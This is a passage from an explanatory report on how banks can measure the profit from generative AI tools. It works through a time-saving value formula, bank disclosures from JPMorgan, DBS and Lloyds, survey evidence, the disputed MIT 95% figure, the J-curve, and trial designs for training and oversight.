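| | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI tool | 5 | 6 |
| With the AI tool | 6 | 9 |

The tool alone adds one memo and the new process alone adds one, but together they add four. Only the extra two, which come from the combination, make redesign a complement to AI in the strict sense. A trial with just the bottom row would show a gain of three memos from the new process, although the bank could have had one of them without buying any AI.

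In a trial with four equal groups, a bank needs about four times as many analysts to detect the extra effect of combining a generative AI tool with another intervention as to detect an effect of the same size from the tool alone.

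## From time saved to profit

When an analyst finishes a sound loan memo an hour sooner, the bank's profit rises only if the bank stops paying for that hour or the analyst spends it on work that brings in money or prevents a loss. Otherwise, the bank pays the same salary and collects the same interest. Trials that measure time and output do not measure this effect on profit, so a bank has to work it out from its own records.

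### A formula for a tool's value

For a tool that speeds up a task,

monthly value = n × (m ÷ 60) × w × u − E − C

where n is the number of tasks a month, m is the minutes saved on each after review, and w is the cost of an hour of staff time. The share of the freed time that the bank puts to paying use is u. E is the monthly cost of any errors the old process would not have made, and C is the cost of running the tool and of the training, testing and monitoring around it.

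The following figures for the memo bank are illustrative. The bank handles 2,000 memos a month and has kept its old process, so the tool saves only 70 minutes a memo after subtracting the time the analyst spends checking the draft. That frees about 2,333 hours a month, for which the bank pays $140,000 at $60 an hour including overheads. Extra errors cost $14,000 a month, roughly three more bad memos at $5,000 each, and running and capability costs come to $40,000.

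| Share of freed time put to use (u) | Value of that time | Errors and costs | Monthly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $28,000 | $54,000 | −$26,000 |
| 0.5 | $70,000 | $54,000 | +$16,000 |
| 1 | $140,000 | $54,000 | +$86,000 |

The bank breaks even when u is 54,000 ÷ 140,000, or about 0.39. In every row of the table, the bank could truthfully report that AI had saved its analysts 2,333 hours.

One reason u is often low is that the freed time is split among teams. Each of the memo bank's ten regional teams frees about 233 hours a month, and a full-time post is about 160. If every team leaves one vacancy unfilled, the bank saves the pay for 160 of each team's 233 hours, and u is 0.69. Teams half that size would each free about 117 hours, too few to leave a post unfilled. They could still cut overtime or take on more applications, but u would be zero if they spent the time polishing memos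 that then wait for the same weekly committee.

At u = 0.2, the tool would have to save 135 minutes a memo to break even, almost twice what it does. The bank also has to measure the time saved accurately, since staff tend to overestimate it. If the tool actually saves 40 minutes a memo instead of 70, the $16,000 gain at u = 0.5 becomes a $14,000 loss.

Running costs may rise. Suppliers charge for models by the token, a small chunk of text, and an agent that takes many steps uses a lot of them. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, called this cost trivial for 2026 but forecast a meaningful acceleration, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*.

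The formula leaves out a tool's benefits other than saving time, such as catching fraud or keeping customers who would have gone to a faster lender. A bank can add these separately, provided it counts only the profit on business it would not otherwise have had.

### What banks count as value

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, does not count scattered hours saved with generative AI as a financial gain because it sees no matching reduction in headcount. In the bank's *2026 Company Update* (2026), its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that 150,000 people used its generative AI platform every week and thought it saved them four hours a week. "That's not in an NPV," he added. (Net present value, or NPV, is a project's expected gains minus its costs, with later sums counting for less.) At $60 an hour over 46 working weeks, those hours would be worth about $1.7 billion a year.

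JPMorgan Chase counts the revenue, avoided cost and reduced fraud or risk from particular projects. Derek Waldron, who runs its AI programme, explains in McKinsey's *JPMorgan Chase’s Derek Waldron on building an AI-first bank culture* that the bank estimates the benefit of each initiative before starting it and again when it goes live. He says the total benefit, before costs, is growing by 30% to 40% a year. He also warns that small time savings within a long process "often just shift bottlenecks".

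In October 2025, Dimon said that the bank spent $2 billion a year on AI and saved about the same amount, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan’s Dimon Says AI Cost Savings Now Match Money Spent* (2025). The programme therefore roughly broke even on costs alone. The savings are weak evidence of the return on generative AI because they come partly from older machine learning, which Barnum says has improved marketing and fraud detection for many years.

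An outsider could hardly find $2 billion in JPMorganChase's accounts, since it equals about 1% of the $185.6 billion in revenue the bank reported for 2025. The bank expected expenses to rise by about $9 billion in 2026, to $105 billion, for reasons that include new branches, more bankers and inflation. Barnum told investors that no single efficiency initiative was likely to be material to a firm of that size. He did cite a visible change in the consumer bank, where accounts per operations employee rose 6% in a year, though AI was only one possible cause.

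DBS, the largest bank in Singapore, publishes the highest figure for the economic value of its data analytics and AI relative to its size. Its *CIO statement* puts that value at about S$1 billion in 2025, from more than 2,000 models in over 430 uses. According to FCC Singapore, the French chamber of commerce there, the 2024 figure was S$750 million. In Chaban's *The trust* (2026), Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, explains that DBS gives the AI to one group but not another and counts the difference in revenue, cost or risk as value.

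This is the best method any of these banks describes, because it does not rely on staff guesses. However, Panchmatia does not say whether the groups are chosen at random. Adding up hundreds of separate differences can also count the same money twice. If two AI tools each nudge a customer towards the same deposit account, both comparisons may include the deposit. Like JPMorgan's savings, the S$1 billion covers much more than generative AI.

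Panchmatia's example shows how easy it is to assume a value for u without examining it. He says that a salesperson who saves 30% to 40% of the time spent preparing for calls can do 30% to 40% more selling. This is true only if the salesperson spends as much time preparing as selling. Someone who prepares for ten hours a week and sells for 25 would save about three and a half hours, enough for 14% more selling. Panchmatia concedes that revenue would rise by less than selling time.

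Lloyds Banking Group reports the value of generative AI separately, at around £50 million in 2025, and expects more than £100 million in additional value in 2026, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI* (2026). The 2025 figure is less than 1% of the £6.7 billion pre-tax profit that Scottish Financial News' *AI and efficiency drive Bank of Scotland-owner Lloyds to £6.7bn profit* reports, and about £750 for each of the bank's 67,000 employees. This value also isn't necessarily profit. Lloyds credits its tools with faster search in the app and quicker answers to customers, but the bank may still pay staff for the time that quicker answers save.

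BBVA's randomised training trial may eventually offer better evidence than any of these totals, because it will measure sales. Extra sales are much closer to profit than hours saved, although the bank would still have to subtract the cost of making them.

### Who keeps the savings

Dimon said on the July 2026 earnings call that JPMorgan had reduced jobs by 30% or 40% in some areas and offered most of those people jobs elsewhere in the bank (Webull, *JPMorgan Chase Reports Q2 2026 Results*, 2026). Moving someone to another department saves money only if that department would otherwise have hired, as it often would at a growing bank. JPMorganChase says it will reinvest freed capacity in growth and that a smaller headcount is not the goal.

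Firms may not keep even the savings that show up in their accounts. "The ultimate beneficiary of AI will be our customers," Dimon said on the same call, according to PYMNTS's *The Real Bank Earnings Story Was the AI Spending Boom*. Competitors use the same technology, and small banks will get it through their software suppliers. If banks could keep such gains, he argued, computerisation would already have raised their margins to 80%.

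Very little competition would erase the memo bank's $16,000 gain. Suppose half of its 2,000 monthly applications become loans averaging $100,000, or $100 million of new lending a month. If a rival forced the bank to cut its rate on those loans by 0.016 percentage points, the bank would lose $16,000 in interest over one year.

In McKinsey's central scenario, AI saves banks about $700 billion in costs worldwide, but competition passes much of that on to customers. Kevin Buehler, a senior partner at the firm, expects the industry's return on tangible equity (profit relative to shareholders' equity, excluding intangible assets) to fall by one or two percentage points from about 10.3%. He thinks pioneers could gain up to four points. These are only scenarios, and McKinsey has a commercial interest in them because it advises banks that want to be pioneers. Still, they give a bank a reason to invest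 that formulas based on today's prices would miss, because a bank that doesn't invest may lose income as others cut prices.

### What firms say about their profits

The Cambridge survey asked 279 financial firms how AI had affected their overall profitability. About 40% reported an increase (10% a significant one), 43% reported no change and 17% did not know. One firm reported a decrease. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance takes this as a sign that the downside risk is low, but managers who championed a tool may report a small loss as "no change".

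Several kinds of firm reported gains more often than others. These shares leave out firms that did not know.

| Group | Share reporting higher profit | Comparison group | Share reporting higher profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend over $100,000 a year on AI | 61% | Spend less | 40% |
| Scaling or transforming with AI | 64% | Earlier stages | 33% |
| Fintechs | 56% | Traditional institutions | 34% |
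| Models built in-house or fine-tuned | 54% | Off-the-shelf or vendor-built models | 39% |
| 50 employees or more | 49% | Fewer than 50 | 47% |

Preparedness follows the same pattern. Among firms that reported higher profit, 23% called their workforce highly prepared for AI, compared with 6% of those that reported no change. In both groups, 56% called it moderately prepared.

None of this shows that spending or training raised profits. The gap between high and low spenders is too large to be chance, but something else, such as better management, could explain it. Suppose 70% of well-managed firms and 30% of badly managed ones report higher profits, whatever they spend on AI. If three quarters of high spenders but only a quarter of low spenders are well managed, 60% of high spenders and 40% of low spenders will report higher profits. Those figures are almost exactly what the survey found,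 even though spending has no effect in this example.

Causation may also run the other way, since profitable firms can afford more AI and better training. The Centre calls preparedness a leading indicator of financial returns, but respondents answered questions about both in the same questionnaire, so the survey did not measure preparedness before returns. Elsewhere the Centre warns against inferring causation from its figures and suggests that spending may result from good leadership. Drew Propson of the World Economic Forum, a contributor to the Centre's report, calls the link between spending and profit a "compelling, evidence-based case" for budget discussions, but a finance director should want stronger evidence.

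The survey covers every kind of AI, but 49% of the firms that use generative AI reported higher profits, about the same as the 48% among all firms that gave a definite answer. Firms that used specialist techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, reported gains more often, but they also tended to spend more.

Many firms may not know what AI has done for them. In the survey, 55% had difficulty measuring its value. The share was 60% among firms that were scaling AI, 71% among traditional institutions, and 76% (34 of 45) among institutions with more than 5,000 staff. One good tool can visibly change a small lender's annual costs, but its effect can be harder to isolate in a large bank, where dozens of other changes affect the same cost line in the same quarter.

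Executives outside finance give a similar picture. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. NBER, which published the paper, reports in *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* that the responses were collected between November 2025 and January 2026 and that roughly 70% of the firms had adopted AI. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%.

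These numbers are modest compared with the time savings that workers report. In the European Central Bank's survey, workers said that AI saved them three hours a week. If half of a firm's staff saved that much of a 40-hour week, the firm would free 3.75% of its working time. A productivity gain of 1.4% would then mean that the firm had put a little over a third of that time to use. The two surveys covered different people and periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a low u may be normal.

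A survey of nearly 750 American executives was more positive. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found gains in labour productivity that varied by sector and that the executives expected to grow in 2026. The two results can both be true, because a few firms with clear gains can raise the average while most see none. The researchers explain in a column for RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, that they asked executives directly about the effect of AI because ordinary company results also reflect many other shocks. But an executive who cannot separate those shocks in the accounts has to guess.

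Few studies use bank records rather than opinions, and their findings are less encouraging. Those already described linked heavier AI investment to higher operational losses and lower stability, but their data mostly predate generative AI, and they did not weigh these harms against the gains.

### The claim that 95% of pilots return nothing

The best-known figure on returns comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by MIT NANDA, a research project on AI agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report's summary puts corporate spending on generative AI at $30 billion to $40 billion and concludes that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Aditya Challapally, the lead author, told Fortune (2025) that the models were not the main problem and blamed a "learning gap".

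The 95% figure appears in three forms that mean different things. The first is that 95% of organisations get no return. The second is that only 5% of integrated pilots earn millions, while most have no measurable effect on profit and loss. The third is that only 5% of custom-built tools reach production. A firm that makes money on one of 20 pilots has a 95% failure rate in the second sense, but it does not count as an organisation with no return.

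The evidence is a review of more than 300 public AI projects, 52 interviews and a survey of 153 senior leaders. BigDATAwire criticises the project for not explaining how it derived the 95% figure from this evidence. It also reports complaints that the project treated pilots with modest benefits as failures and that it has ties to companies developing protocols for AI agents. Those companies would benefit if firms concluded that their current tools cannot learn.

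A pilot with "no measurable effect" may still have had an effect. Three quarters of large institutions in the Cambridge survey find the value of AI hard to measure, so many useful pilots would fail a test that requires a measurable effect. A high failure rate can also be sensible when experiments are cheap. If 100 pilots cost $100,000 each and five of them return $5 million each, the firm spends $10 million and gets $25 million back.

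The report's advice is no better supported than its headline. It found that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for internal builds. In the Cambridge survey, firms that built or fine-tuned their own models reported higher profits more often than those that bought them. Deployment is a different outcome from profit, and firms in both studies chose their own approach, so I would not use either result to decide whether to build or buy. I would not quote the 95% figure either, partly because it describes pilots from 2025 or earlier, which used much weaker models than those a bank can rent now.

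### Complementary investment and the J-curve

Challapally's diagnosis could be right even though his number is weak. Banks that publish gains tend to credit changes around the technology. Computer Weekly's *DBS rewires operating models for AI reasoning era* reports that DBS attributes its S$1 billion to re-engineering how the bank works, not to adding tools to existing workflows. Mike Mayo, a bank analyst at Wells Fargo, expects the long-term gains to go to large firms that combine their own data with "disciplined process redesign", according to Banking Dive. Both are opinions, but the formula is a reason to take them seriously.

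Two investments are complements when each makes the other worth more. Training and redesign are complements because the value of the time saved depends on the minutes saved per memo multiplied by u, the share of freed time the bank uses. Suppose that training raises the minutes saved on each memo from 70 to 84. The extra minutes are worth $5,600 a month if the bank uses a fifth of the freed time and $14,000 if it uses half. A redesign that raises u from 0.2 to 0.5 would be worth $42,000 a month with untrained analysts and $50,400 with trained ones. A bank that buys only the training may therefore correctly find that it doesn't pay for itself.

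Ten more minutes of checking per memo costs $10,000 a month when u is 0.5, but $4,000 when u is 0.2. If the extra checking halves the $14,000 of error losses, it saves $7,000, enough to cover its cost when u is 0.2 but not when u is 0.5. A bank that can't find paying work for its analysts' spare time should therefore let them spend more of it on review, while a bank with plenty of such work needs to target its checks more carefully.

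These investments cost money before they bring any in. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how this distorts measured productivity. A broadly useful technology needs new processes and skills, most of which statisticians do not record as assets. While firms build them, they use labour and money with little recorded output, so productivity looks worse than it is. Later, firms draw on these unrecorded assets, and productivity looks better than it is. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

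A bank's accounts can follow the same pattern. In this illustration, the memo bank spends an extra $50,000 a month on training and redesign for six months, and u rises as the changes take effect.

| Months | u | Monthly value | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.2 | −$76,000 | −$456,000 |
| 7–12 | 0.5 | +$16,000 | −$360,000 |
| 13–18 | 0.7 | +$44,000 | −$96,000 |
| 19–24 | 0.7 | +$44,000 | +$168,000 |

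The project has lost $360,000 after a year but pays for itself in month 21. Part of the early loss comes from accounting. The bank records the $300,000 of training and redesign as an expense at once, although the new process may last for years. Spread over five years, it would cost $5,000 a month, and the monthly loss in the first six months would be $31,000 instead of $76,000. Dimon made the same point in July when he said that some expenses would show very good returns if his bank accounted for them as investments.

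McElheran and colleagues found a dip and later rise in American factories, which supports this idea with company data. However, the pandemic began between their two survey years and may have helped or hurt the factories that had adopted AI. Factories also differ from banks, so the study is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its length or depth in a bank.

People can use the J-curve to excuse any loss in a budget meeting, because failing and promising projects both lose money in the first year. A bank can tell them apart by tracking u and the error losses instead of the total. In the example, u should have risen well above 0.2 by month 12. If it has not, the bank has no reason to expect the curve to rise.

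### Measuring the return to training or oversight

A staggered rollout lets a bank compare trained and untrained branches fairly while still training everyone. For example, a bank with 60 branches that already use the same drafting tool could draw lots to divide them into four groups of 15, then train one group at a time.

| Group | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool only | Trained | Trained | Trained |
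| 2 | Tool only | Tool only | Trained | Trained |
| 3 | Tool only | Tool only | Tool only | Trained |
| 4 | Tool only | Tool only | Tool only | Tool only |

Group 4 gets its training the following January. The first quarter shows how the branches compared before any training. In each later quarter, trained and untrained branches face the same interest rates, season and model version, so those cannot explain a difference between them. By the end of the year, the bank can also test the J-curve on its own staff by checking whether group 1, with nine months of practice, gains more than group 3, which has just finished the course.

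The bank should compare newly trained branches only with those still waiting for training, because branches trained earlier may still be improving. Suppose training adds $1,000 to a branch's profit in the first quarter and $3,000 in each later quarter. Between spring and summer, group 2 gains $1,000 from its new training, while group 1, trained a quarter earlier, gains another $2,000. Using group 1 as the comparison would wrongly suggest that training reduced group 2's profit by $1,000.

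Profit is a poor measure of a training programme, even in a well-run trial, because the effect of any single programme is likely to be too small to detect. Suppose that branches' quarterly profits still differ by about 10% for unrelated reasons after the bank allows for past results. With 30 trained and 30 untrained branches, as in July to September, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 7% or more. To detect an effect of 1.4%, the productivity gain that executives predicted over three years, it would need about 1,600 branches.

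The bank will do better to measure the parts of the formula and calculate the money from them. System logs show the minutes per memo, and independent rechecks show the errors. To estimate u, the bank can track overtime, contractors, unfilled vacancies and the number of applications each branch handles. If the trial finds that training saves five more minutes per memo across 2,000 memos a month, the saving is worth $5,000 a month at u = 0.5. Three hours of training for 100 analysts costs $18,000 of their time, so the course would pay for itself in under four months at u = 0.5 and in nine months at u = 0.2.

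A trial of training has to randomize whole branches, but a trial of oversight can randomize individual memos, with a computer assigning each one to a standard or a longer check. This gives the oversight trial far more independent comparisons than 60 branches can. Analysts may carry habits from one kind of check into the other, which would make the longer check look less useful than it is.

Serious errors are rare, so the trial still has to be large. If the standard check misses serious errors in 2% of memos and the longer check misses them in 1%, the bank needs about 2,300 memos under each check to detect the difference reliably. Rechecking all 4,600 at 80 minutes each takes about 6,100 hours, or roughly $370,000. Preventing 20 serious errors a month at $5,000 each would save $100,000 a month. If the longer checks add ten minutes a memo and u is 0.5, they would cost an extra $10,000 a month,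 and the bank would recover the cost of the trial in a little over four months.
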